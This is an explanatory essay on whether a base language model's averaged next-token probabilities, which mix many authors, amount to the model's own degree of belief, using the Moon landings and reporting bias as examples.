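# Whether a base language model's averaged next-token distribution is its own credence

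## Next-token prediction, author mixtures and degrees of belief

A base language model is a neural network trained only to assign a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Its training text comes from a very large number of authors who disagree with one another. If the text so far is the question "Did people land on the Moon?", the probability of "yes" averages what encyclopedia editors, conspiracy theorists, novelists and people making jokes would write, weighted by how likely each is to be writing at that point. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a claim a credence. It is disputed whether the averaged probability is the model's own credence about the Moon landing, only a forecast of what somebody will write, or no belief of any kind.

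### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers splits into 27 tokens. Given any text so far, the model returns a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities summing to 1. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

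The model handles questions as it does any other text, by predicting the next token. It continues "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" with "Charles" and then "Darwin" because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, which makes an answer a likely continuation.

Developers score the predictions by log loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the author wrote "all", a model that gave it 0.44 incurs a loss of 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If the author wrote "your", the loss is 1.90. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the average of

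−log p(next token | text so far)

as small as possible over the whole training text. This score penalises overstated and understated probabilities alike. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives the exact minimum for a network that could represent any function at all. Such a network would give each token the fraction of times that it followed precisely that text in the training data.

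Real networks match the frequencies in their training data only some of the time. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data, against counts from that data, and found almost perfect agreement on 20% of a sample that mixed short and long, rare and common strings. Counts also become less informative as strings get longer. A string of twenty or more tokens seldom occurs twice even in an enormous corpus, so the "distribution" after it is usually a single continuation. A new question about the Moon may have no exact precedent in the corpus, and the model then generalises from similar texts, so its averaged answer is not a literal count of what people wrote.

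Developers call this stage pretraining, and it produces a base model. To make a chatbot, they then adjust the network to respond to users as a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that post-training imposes one consistent voice, after which the model is no longer a simple mixture of human writers.

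*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that illustrates how far post-training can shift next-token probabilities. In the test text, a user flips a coin to choose Claude's next task. Heads means a harmless exercise about dice, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the text, its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 0.5, which is the sensible answer for a coin flip. Anyone who wants to know about the average over authors has to examine the base model.

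### Models as simulators of authors

A predictor that ignored who was writing would predict badly, even though the log loss has no term for authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines a text that presents the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person who did believe it would be likely to believe.

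Andreas tested the idea on a small scale with an imaginary encyclopedia. It had three kinds of author in equal numbers: those who believe one set of propositions, those who believe a different set, and those who believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article was unsigned and had a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it generate its own. Of the generated articles, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. The network had learned to represent the kinds of author without labels because doing so improved its predictions. The setting is very clean, and Andreas concedes that real models infer their authors much less neatly.

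In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus called such a model a simulator, which became the best-known name for the idea. On this view, the network relates to the characters in its text roughly as the laws of physics relate to the objects they govern. The same network can produce both an honest witness and a liar without being either character.

Marks and colleagues restated the idea in February 2026 as the persona selection model, crediting both Andreas and janus. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, real and fictional, and that post-training then selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. In a stricter version they describe, a base model given some text implicitly maintains a distribution over hypotheses about where the text comes from, including what sort of author wrote it, and each post-training example raises the weight of the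 hypotheses that predicted it. They think this version is somewhat too strong, but their reservations concern what post-training does to a model. They consider it sensible to attribute beliefs to a character in the text, but risky to attribute them to the network that produces the character.

### The author mixture

The picture can be put as a formula. Let *a* stand for a kind of author and *x* for something that might get written. Then

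p(x) = Σ p(a) p(x | a),

where the sum runs over all kinds of author. Here p(a) is the author weight, the probability that an author of kind *a* is writing, and p(x | a) is the probability that such an author would write *x*. This is the author mixture. Kang and colleagues write it with an integral in place of the sum, and let the variable range over states of a speaker, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. An "author" in this sense is a way of writing more than a person. A novelist at work on a villain's speech and the same novelist writing to the bank count as two.

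The right-hand side is what statisticians call a prior-predictive distribution. *Prior predictive distribution* (aloctavodia, 2024) defines this as the distribution of a new data point after averaging over the model's unknown parameters, weighting each value by its prior probability. In the author mixture, the unknown parameter is the author, and "prior" means that there is no evidence yet about who that is. Once there is evidence, the average becomes a posterior-predictive distribution. As Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* explains, the only difference is that the posterior-predictive distribution conditions on the observed data, while the prior-predictive distribution conditions on no data.

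In the discussion under Gelman's *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference* (2024), a reader considers a bag with two dice, one with a single face marked 1 and one with three. Someone draws a die at random and rolls it. The probability of a 1 is the average of 1/6 and 1/2, which is 1/3, although neither die lands on 1 at that rate. If the person rolls the same die twice, the probability of two 1s is 5/36, compared with 4/36 if the person returns the die and draws again at random before the second roll. The probability is higher with the same die because a first 1 is evidence about which die was drawn. It raises the probability that the die is the one with three 1s from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability of another 1 from 1/3 to 5/12.

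A prompt, meaning the text one gives the model to continue, does to the authors what the first roll does to the dice. With a prompt *q* the mixture becomes

p(x | q) = Σ p(a | q) p(x | a, q),

and by Bayes' theorem the new weights are p(a | q) = p(a) p(q | a) / p(q). Authors who would have been likely to write the prompt gain weight, and the others lose it.

A question put to a base model is itself a prompt, so it changes the weights on different kinds of author. For example, the question of whether people landed on the Moon appears rarely in encyclopedias and fairly often on quiz pages and conspiracy forums. No wording is neutral, so the only workable meaning of a model's "unconditioned" or "prior" answer is its answer to a prompt that does not specify an author. "Averaged distribution" will mean the next-token distribution in that case.

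In that exchange, Gelman advises reading predictive distributions literally, as predictions of the data one would see if one drew again. On that reading, the averaged distribution predicts what a newly drawn author would write after the question. Treating it as an opinion on the question itself is a further step.

### A worked example

Suppose for simplicity that only "yes" or "no" can follow the question "Did people land on the Moon?" The numbers in this table are invented.

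| Kind of author | Probability of writing "yes" | Weight, no author specified | Weight, after a prompt that reads like a conspiracy forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic writers | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sceptics about the landings | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Jokers and novelists | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With no author specified, the probability of "yes" is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.779.

After the forum prompt it is

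0.2 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.348.

The answer changes from a fairly confident yes to a lean towards no only because the weights on the authors change. The facts about the Moon stay the same, and so do the authors' opinions, which are listed in the second column of both sums. A shift this large requires a sceptic to be 18 times as likely as an encyclopedic writer to produce the forum-style prompt, and a joker or novelist to be twice as likely. These ratios do not seem too high for text full of a forum's slang and grievances.

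When no author is specified, "no" has probability 0.221. Sceptics, who sincerely doubt the landings, account for 0.095 of that. Jokers and novelists account for 0.12, more than half, and many of them are not trying to answer the question.

### What would make the number a credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a credence as the strength of a person's belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proposition is something true or false, such as that people landed on the Moon. Most Bayesians hold that credences are coherent only if they obey the probability axioms: no credence is negative, credences in mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. In the usual illustration, someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation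 should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Together the bets cost $105 and exactly one of them returns $100, so this person loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

A next-token distribution sums to 1 over tokens by construction, but this does not make it coherent over propositions. The probability of "yes" after "Did people land on the Moon?" and the probability of "yes" after "Is it false that people landed on the Moon?" need not sum to 1, because they come from two different prompts, each with its own set of author weights.

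A credence also differs from a belief about frequencies. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) gives the example of Amy, who is 50% confident that her package has arrived. Her confidence isn't plausibly about any series of deliveries, and in any case she is thinking about this package, not a ratio. Likewise, having credence 0.779 that people landed on the Moon is different from believing that 77.9% of authors would say so. This matters for base models because log loss trains them to match frequencies. How often a network outputs "yes" may reproduce how often people write it, but it takes further argument to show that this frequency is also a degree of belief about the Moon.

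A text credence is a degree of belief about which words somebody will write, and a world credence is a degree of belief about whether those words are true. A sensible person's two credences can differ. For example, a historian who is certain that the landings happened and is shown the forum page might give "yes" a probability of 0.348 as the next word.

Inferring a credence in a proposition from token probabilities requires a bridge principle. Philosophers use the term for the rule that connects credences with acceptable bets, as in the $75 and $30 example. For a language model, the simplest candidate is that its credence in a claim equals the probability it assigns to "yes" after the matching question.

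Any such rule has to account for reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Newspapers, for example, report plane crashes but rarely mention safe landings. One can also check a rule's results against the facts. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other values. Accurate text credences do not guarantee good calibration, since a model could predict the conspiracy forum perfectly and still be badly wrong about the Moon.

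One position is that the 0.779 is a world credence, meaning that the averaged distribution is the model's own degree of belief that people landed on the Moon. The main objection is that it is only a text credence, a degree of belief that the next word will be "yes", counting jokers and novelists among the possible writers. Andreas takes a third position, that a base model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs has no belief about any proposition, and that beliefs belong only to the individual authors it models in a given context.

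## The case for treating the average as the model's credence

Nobody seems to have published an unqualified defence of the view that the averaged distribution is a world credence, so the case below is a reconstruction, partly from writers who come close to that view. The four arguments are that log loss makes the model's output an honest bet, that averaging over open hypotheses is what a rational person does under uncertainty, that the average belongs to the model as a whole, and that obtaining it doesn't require choosing a favoured author.

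Researchers who test language models often talk as if something like this view were true. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a common method. A researcher gives a model the text "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and takes a probability of 75% for "True" to mean that the model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed the film. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean this literally, because researchers ascribe confidence in claims about the world. If "confidence" were shorthand for token probabilities, they would ascribe it only in claims about which token comes next. Some researchers also want models to be honest, not just to produce useful numbers, and worry that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that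 language models have credences, and they doubt that this method would measure them.

Hofweber and colleagues come closer to the view in *Are language models rational?* (2024). They grant that token probabilities concern the next token and not strength of belief, but they still construct a credence from them. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests how models form beliefs about a coin from its past tosses. One of its measures of belief is the probability of "H" relative to "T" as the next token.

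### A bet on the next token

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she holds. Log loss is proper, and the proof for a yes/no case is short.

Let *p* be the forecaster's own probability for "yes" and *q* the probability she states. Her loss is −log q if the answer is "yes" and −log(1 − q) if it is "no", so the loss she expects is

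L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to *q* is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q),

which is zero only where p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, that is, where q = p. The second derivative, p/q² + (1 − p)/(1 − q)², is always positive, so this point is the minimum. A forecaster whose own probability is 0.779 expects a loss of 0.528 if she says so. She expects 0.693 if she states 0.5 and 0.702 if she states 0.95, so exaggerating that much costs her slightly more than pretending to have no idea.

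Other rules would not have this effect. Suppose the penalty were 1 − *q* after a "yes" and *q* after a "no". The expected penalty would then be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *q* rises whenever *p* is above one half, so the forecaster would do best to state 1. Scoring people on how often they guess right has the same drawback. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a coin that favours heads. The most accurate guesser says "heads" every time, so a system that aims only at accuracy should give heads a probability of 1, whatever the size of the bias.

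One can also read log loss as a bet in which the model must divide all its money among the tokens in its vocabulary. It loses every stake except the one on the token that comes next, which pays out at fixed odds. If it staked a share *q* on that token, the logarithm of its winnings is log *q* plus a constant, so lowering the expected log loss is the same as raising the expected logarithm of the winnings. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, proposed measuring degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. By that standard, a base model's beliefs are unusually well documented, because pretraining consists of an enormous number of such bets.

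But the bets pay out on tokens. A bet on "yes" wins if the author writes "yes", whether or not people landed on the Moon. So *p* in the derivation has to be the probability that "yes" comes next, and the proof doesn't justify replacing it with the probability that people landed there.

Economists' theories of credence lead to the same conclusion. Keeling and Street explain that economists in the tradition of Leonard Savage define an agent's credences through its choices. If an agent's preferences among possible acts obey certain axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility relative to exactly one credence function. If we count a model's stakes as choices, this approach might give it credences, but in propositions such as "the next token is 'yes'". Keeling and Street think researchers mean something stronger anyway, a real mental state that helps cause behaviour.

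For some texts the difference between a token and an event hardly matters. In a plain record of coin tosses, "H" appears when the coin lands heads, so a bet on the token is equivalent to a bet on the coin. More generally, Wagner and Abend state that a model of text gives the right probabilities for events only if its training text consists entirely of faithful reports that occur as often as the events do, a condition that text about the Moon landings does not meet.

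The derivation also starts from a forecaster who already has a probability and must decide what to state. A network has no private number that it could report honestly or dishonestly. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience member objects that language models can't respond to incentives, and the speaker answers that their developers train them with scoring rules. The speaker is right about the training, but training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the text, and the dispute is about whether those outputs then count as beliefs. A supporter of the view can reply that a forecaster with no private number has nothing to misreport, so the stated number is the only candidate for its belief. That may be so, but the number is still only a candidate for a belief about the next token, not for a belief about something the text describes,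 such as the Moon.

### Averaging over authors

A Bayesian who is unsure which of several hypotheses is true averages over them, as in the example of the two dice. *Same Answer, Different Future* uses a standard example. An observer starts out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses. Her probability for heads on the next toss is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

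After 6 heads in 8 tosses, the observer's average over all the possible biases of the coin is 0.7. By anyone's account, this is her credence that the next toss will land heads, even though she need not think the bias is exactly 0.7 and may well think 0.6 and 0.8 are possible.

The author mixture has the same form, with kinds of author in place of biases. Suppose a forum comment breaks off just before answering the question about the Moon, and two regular contributors are equally likely to have written it. One would write "yes" with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. A model that cannot tell which of them is writing gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, because that minimizes its expected loss. Each contributor knows who is writing and what they think about the Moon, so only the model is uncertain. If the 0.5 is anyone's credence, it must therefore be the model's.

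On this account, the model's own output is the whole distribution, which is the same on every run, and only the random draw differs. This also answers the objection that a model has no settled view if it answers "yes" on some runs and "no" on others.

But the hypotheses are about who is writing. Each possible bias of a coin fixes how likely heads is, so averaging over biases gives a probability of heads. Averaging over kinds of author gives a probability that someone writes "yes", because each kind fixes how likely such people are to write it.

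The weights differ accordingly. Someone who wanted to know about the Moon could consult the same three kinds of author as in the earlier table, but would weight them by how far she trusted each as a witness. If she gave encyclopedic writers 0.95, sceptics 0.01 and the jokers and novelists 0.04, the result would be

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.965,

compared with 0.779 when the weights are how often each kind of author writes. These weights are invented as well, but the formula and the authors are unchanged.

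The two kinds of weight also depend on different evidence. The forum-style prompt in the worked example was strong evidence about the author, but it should hardly have changed anyone's credence about the Moon.

### What a predictor of text has to know

A supporter can reply that this contrast between text and world is too sharp, because what people write depends partly on what happened. Tide tables follow the tides, match reports usually follow the match, and even novels set in Paris tend to include the Seine. Text is therefore real data about the world, and a network that predicts it well must have learned a great deal about the world. On this account, a base model has the knowledge but lacks a convenient way for people to ask for it. Developers could provide one by labelling the training text with its author, date and type of publication. A user could then ask for, say, the contents of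 a news article from a given year instead of hoping that the prompt suggested one.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, support part of this. They describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from a language model's training to predict tokens that it does nothing else. The training objective shaped the system but doesn't fully describe what the system does. A network may have learned to compute many other things because they help with prediction.

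Goldstein and Levinstein's (2026) main example of this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is a well-known experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The model mostly produced legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a much smaller network that reads the model's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from this and similar work that language models represent the world, although pretraining puts no direct pressure on them to represent the truth.

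This is good evidence that a text predictor can contain information about things other than text. It is weaker evidence that the averaged output is the model's credence. The Othello model outputs a list of probabilities for the next move, but Li and colleagues used a probe to find the colour of a square in the network's internal activity, not in that list. If a base model similarly contains the information that people landed on the Moon, it could still give "yes" a probability of 0.779, because it also has to predict text written by jokers and novelists. The more information about the world a model contains, the more its internal representations can differ from its output.

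Treating an internal representation as a credence would also require further argument. Keeling and Street note that probes can use a model's internal activity to distinguish true sentences from false ones better than chance, but that the same result would appear if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. A state that distinguishes true from false also need not come in degrees, as a credence must.

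### The whole model and its parts

Someone who knows a flat-earther well can tell you what the flat-earther would say about Antarctica. She is answering as if the flat-earther were speaking, so the answer isn't her own opinion. Her own opinion is what she would say without that supposition. The same reasoning seems to apply to a base model. Each simulated author's answer is a conditional probability, p(x | a), given that an author of kind *a* is writing. Removing that condition leaves the average, which draws on what the model has learned about all the authors and how common each of them is. According to this argument, if any opinion belongs to the model rather than to one of its characters, it is the average.

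Interpretationism gives some philosophical support for looking at the model as a whole. It holds, roughly, that a system has a belief if attributing that belief is part of the best way to make sense of what the system does. On this view, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, attitudes rest on patterns across all of a system's behaviour. A single character in a single text would be too small a sample of that behaviour.

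However, a whole can produce an output without having an opinion. If 52% of an electorate votes to join a currency union, the result belongs to the electorate and not to any individual voter, and it reflects everybody's views in proportion to their numbers. But it would be odd to conclude that the electorate is 52% confident that joining is a good idea. The woman with the flat-earther friend is different because we already know that she has opinions of her own, which she can give once she stops speaking for her friend. Whether a base model has opinions of its own is the question at issue.

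*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that the average is the model's credence. A bare language model is a function from text to probabilities and does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. Shanahan finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in the function, but misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. In his view, the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that can, for example, walk over to a pot to see whether it is full of water, and then change what they do and say. As Shanahan makes clear, this is a point about how to use the word. Other writers deny outright that base models have beliefs, and their position needs separate treatment.

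Recent interpretationist work gives the whole-model argument only limited help. David Lewis, whose work on "radical interpretation" in the 1970s is a standard source for the approach, took credences to explain behaviour only in combination with desires, so an interpreter has to find both. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this kind of test to language models, asking whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find suggestive evidence in how models play games, but do not think it decisive. They also ask mainly about chatbots rather than the underlying models. A base model that argues for the landings after one prompt and against them after the next is a worse candidate for this kind of explanation than a chatbot, which tends to keep to one side.

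In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers sets out a related programme for describing AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and goals. The Decoder reports that he places it in the same tradition of radical interpretation. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), he argues that the things we converse with have at least "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not the belief is genuine. But Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to virtual entities rather than to the abstract model. Each entity lasts as long as the memory of one conversation, so two conversations with the same model can involve two believers who disagree. If he is right, interpretation finds beliefs at about the level of the simulated authors, and the average over those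 authors is not any believer's credence.

### No favoured author

The last, more practical argument is that the averaged distribution takes its author weights from training, so it doesn't depend on the researcher's preferences. Suppose a researcher wants to find a base model's credence on a disputed question in nutrition. She could write a prompt that reads like a medical textbook and take the answer from that, but she would then have decided that textbooks are the authority. Someone who trusts athletes' blogs could use the same method and get a different answer. Neither would learn much about the model's own credence, because each chose the kind of source the answer came from.

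An analogy with temperature makes this more attractive. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before a program draws a token. At temperature *T*, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, a probability of 0.779 for "yes" becomes 0.926 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.652 at a temperature of 2. Since a user can get any of these by changing the temperature, it is hard to see how any one of them could be the model's own credence. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary, because training corrected the model's probabilities against real text at that setting. Supporters of the view could say that the author weights from training have the same standing.

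There is still no default prompt, though, in the way that a temperature of 1 is a default for sampling. Keeling and Street observe that models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same. Taking the model's credence from just one of them would be arbitrary. Even leaving out an author's name provides evidence about the kind of text, since newspaper articles usually include one and encyclopedia entries often don't.

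One could average over many wordings of the question, but then somebody has to decide which wordings to include and how much weight to give each. Weighting them by how often people write them would at least avoid a personal choice, but a phrase that mainly conspiracy theorists use would then affect the answer more just because they use it a lot.

The speaker in Hullman's dialogue has a fair reply to complaints of this kind. The beliefs people report also depend on how researchers ask, and we do not usually conclude that people have no beliefs. But the two cases differ in what counts as a mistake. If a person gives 80% in reply to one wording and 60% in reply to another that she knows means the same, she has made a mistake and would probably want to correct one of the numbers. A base model can give the same two numbers and be exactly right both times, because different people use the two wordings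 and go on to write different things. Training it to give one answer to both would make it worse at predicting text.

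## The objection that the average is about what gets written

The main objection to treating 0.779 as the model's credence in the Moon landings is that it is the probability that somebody writes "yes" after the prompt, and people have many reasons for writing "yes" or "no" besides knowing what happened. Someone who makes this objection can accept that a base model may have credences but deny that this one is about the Moon.

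### How often people write a sentence and whether it is true

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, make the distinction formally. They assume that every text comes from a speaker with a belief state *w*, which is a full description of the world as that speaker takes it to be. The speaker produces the text *z* with probability p(z | w). Since the training data do not record anyone's belief state, a language model can only learn the average

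p(z) = Σ p(w) p(z | w).

This is the author mixture with belief states in place of kinds of author, and it gives the expected frequency of *z* in the corpus. The probability that *z* is true is instead the sum of p(w) over the belief states in which *z* holds.

One of their example sentences is "John has at least two cats". Suppose John has none, one, two or three, each with probability 1/4. The sentence is then true with probability 1/2. But people who know how many cats John has normally give the number, so hardly anyone writes the sentence and p(z) is close to zero.

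Merrill and colleagues define p(w) as the probability that a speaker who contributes to the corpus has belief state *w*. The probability that *z* is true, which is a sum of p(w), is therefore the share of speakers who believe *z*, rather than the credence about the world that a supporter of the view needs. In the Moon example, if the jokers and novelists all privately accept the landings, as the encyclopedic writers do, and the sceptics all reject them, that share is 0.9. This is closer to the truth than 0.779 because it ignores what people write in jest. But Merrill and colleagues point out that truthful speakers, in their sense, say what they believe, which may be false.

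None of this is a fault in their paper, which uses the two quantities to prove that whether one sentence entails another can be determined from text probabilities. Almost any prior works for that proof, as long as it gives every belief state some weight, but a credence about the Moon depends heavily on the weights.

### A model that is certain about the Moon

Let *c* be the model's credence that people landed on the Moon, supposing it has one. Let *y*₁ be the probability that an author writes "yes" if people did land there, and *y*₀ the probability that an author writes "yes" if they did not. As before, only "yes" or "no" can follow the question. A model that predicts text as well as possible will then output

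p("yes") = c y₁ + (1 − c) y₀.

Suppose the model is certain that the Moon landings happened, so *c* = 1. Its output is then *y*₁, which is 0.779 in the earlier table. The model's certainty doesn't change how many sceptics and jokers there are. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 instead, its expected log loss would rise from 0.53 to 1.03. With a probability of 1, its loss would be infinite the first time a sceptic answered the question. In either case, training would push the output back towards 0.779.

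The output can also be independent of *c*. Suppose that if the landings had been a hoax, everyone would still have written exactly what they did. Then *y*₀ is also 0.779, *c* drops out of the formula, and the model should output 0.779 whether it is certain of the landings, certain of the hoax or undecided. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because few people who write about the landings have any evidence except other people's reports.

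Subtracting *c* from the output gives the gap between the two credences:

p("yes") − c = (1 − c) y₀ − c (1 − y₁).

So the gap is at most the larger of two error rates: how often writers put "yes" when the answer is no, and how often they put "no" when it is yes. Both rates are zero in an honest record of coin tosses, but in most other writing at least one is above zero.

### Why people write things that are not so

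Some writers are sincerely wrong. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) examines the output of KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims from text. From a large collection of books, news, blogs and Wikipedia articles, KNEXT extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, so 28% of the total were wrong. Not all of the wrong instances are errors by the writers, since a program can misread a sentence that denies the claim, and some of the texts may have been fantasy.

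Other sentences were true when written but no longer are. Gordon and Van Durme mention the many statements that George Bush is the president of the United States, which remained after his presidency ended. A corpus contains old sentences alongside new ones, and an undated prompt does little to separate them.

People also write what they know to be false. A troll who tells a beginner to speed up a computer by deleting its system folder knows that this will break the computer. Liars also tend to repeat their lies. Gordon and Van Durme use the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya as an example of one that we shouldn't accept merely because it is frequent. Some of the people who wrote this believed it, and others presumably found it useful. If a campaign posts the same claim ten thousand times, it adds ten thousand texts to the corpus but no new evidence.

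Fiction writers are neither mistaken nor lying. After "The dragon opened its", a good predictor gives high probability to "eyes", "mouth" and "wings", and nobody would call this a credence about dragons. Merrill and colleagues quote two lines from a poem in the voice of the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók: "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." In their scheme, the lines come from a speaker in Ragnar's belief state, who is much more likely to produce them than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. The scheme thus counts a literary character as a speaker, and a poet who had never held a sword adds weight to Ragnar's belief state. Realistic fiction is less misleading about general facts than about particular ones. A novel about invented people buying groceries still shows that people pay for groceries.

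The problem with jokes is worst where the truth is most obvious. Nearly everyone knows that the Moon is made of rock, so people can answer "cheese" as a joke when asked what it is made of. An even clearer case is "Is the Pope Catholic?", which people mostly write as a sarcastic yes to some other question and then leave unanswered. A base model could give "yes" a low probability after that question, and be right to, although few facts are better known.

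### Reporting bias

Text can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because people choose what to mention. Gordon and Van Durme called this "reporting bias" and measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "exhaled" 169,000 times. "Was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time". KNEXT extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen.

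For crashes, the web text can be compared with real figures. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane. Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash. Yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The text also covers other years and countries, but that doesn't explain a discrepancy this large.

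News coverage shows the same thing today. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with how often the media mention them. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) gives some of the figures: heart disease causes 29% of deaths but gets 4.1% of the *New York Times*'s coverage of death, while terrorism causes less than 0.001% of deaths and gets 18%.

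Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. They attribute the rest of the bias to what people find interesting. A report on a forest fire will not mention the chipmunks, but it will give the number of homes destroyed, even if that number is unsurprising.

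Merrill and colleagues have a formula for a speaker of this kind. The probability that a speaker with belief state *w* produces *z* is proportional to

exp(α × information − cost),

where the information is how much *z* tells the listener about *w*, the cost is something like the length of *z*, and α sets how much information matters to the speaker. If the listener already knows what *z* says, the information is zero and only the cost is left. A sentence can therefore be true, and believed by everybody, and still be very unlikely to appear.

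### The colour of bananas

*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test of reporting bias in language models, examined colour. It found that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of books, presumably because people mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. The study also asked crowd workers what colours 521 common objects come in and compared their answers with language models' predictions. The models, which were small even for 2021, matched the text more closely than they matched the workers' judgements.

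The result did not hold for later, larger models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models the text "It is known that most bananas have the color" and the equivalent for the other objects. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that fills in blanks, had ranked "green" first for a nearly identical sentence. When the prompt began with five worked examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM chose the right colour for more than 80% of objects with a single typical colour. Without the examples, PaLM chose the right colour for only 53%.

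This is good evidence that large models do more than count neighbouring words, but it doesn't show that they have overcome the gap between text and world, because the result depends partly on the wording of the prompt. People who write "It is known that most bananas have the color" normally go on to name the usual colour, so a perfect predictor of text should predict "yellow" there while still assigning "green banana" a higher probability than "yellow banana". The worked examples also help by making it clearer what sort of text this is. The size of the gap depends on the prompt as well as the topic, and Liu and colleagues found a prompt that makes it small.

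Other omissions are harder to repair. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on images and their captions. Someone who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one web-scale collection really describe where things are relative to each other. Models did badly at counting, negation, and relations of space and time. Neither more data nor larger models fixed this, although captions from people told to include such details did help. The researchers regard colour as an easier case, because black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, whereas a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam". These models are not base language models, so the results carry over only by analogy. But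 the cause, that people leave things out, is common to both, and collecting more of the same writing doesn't remove it.

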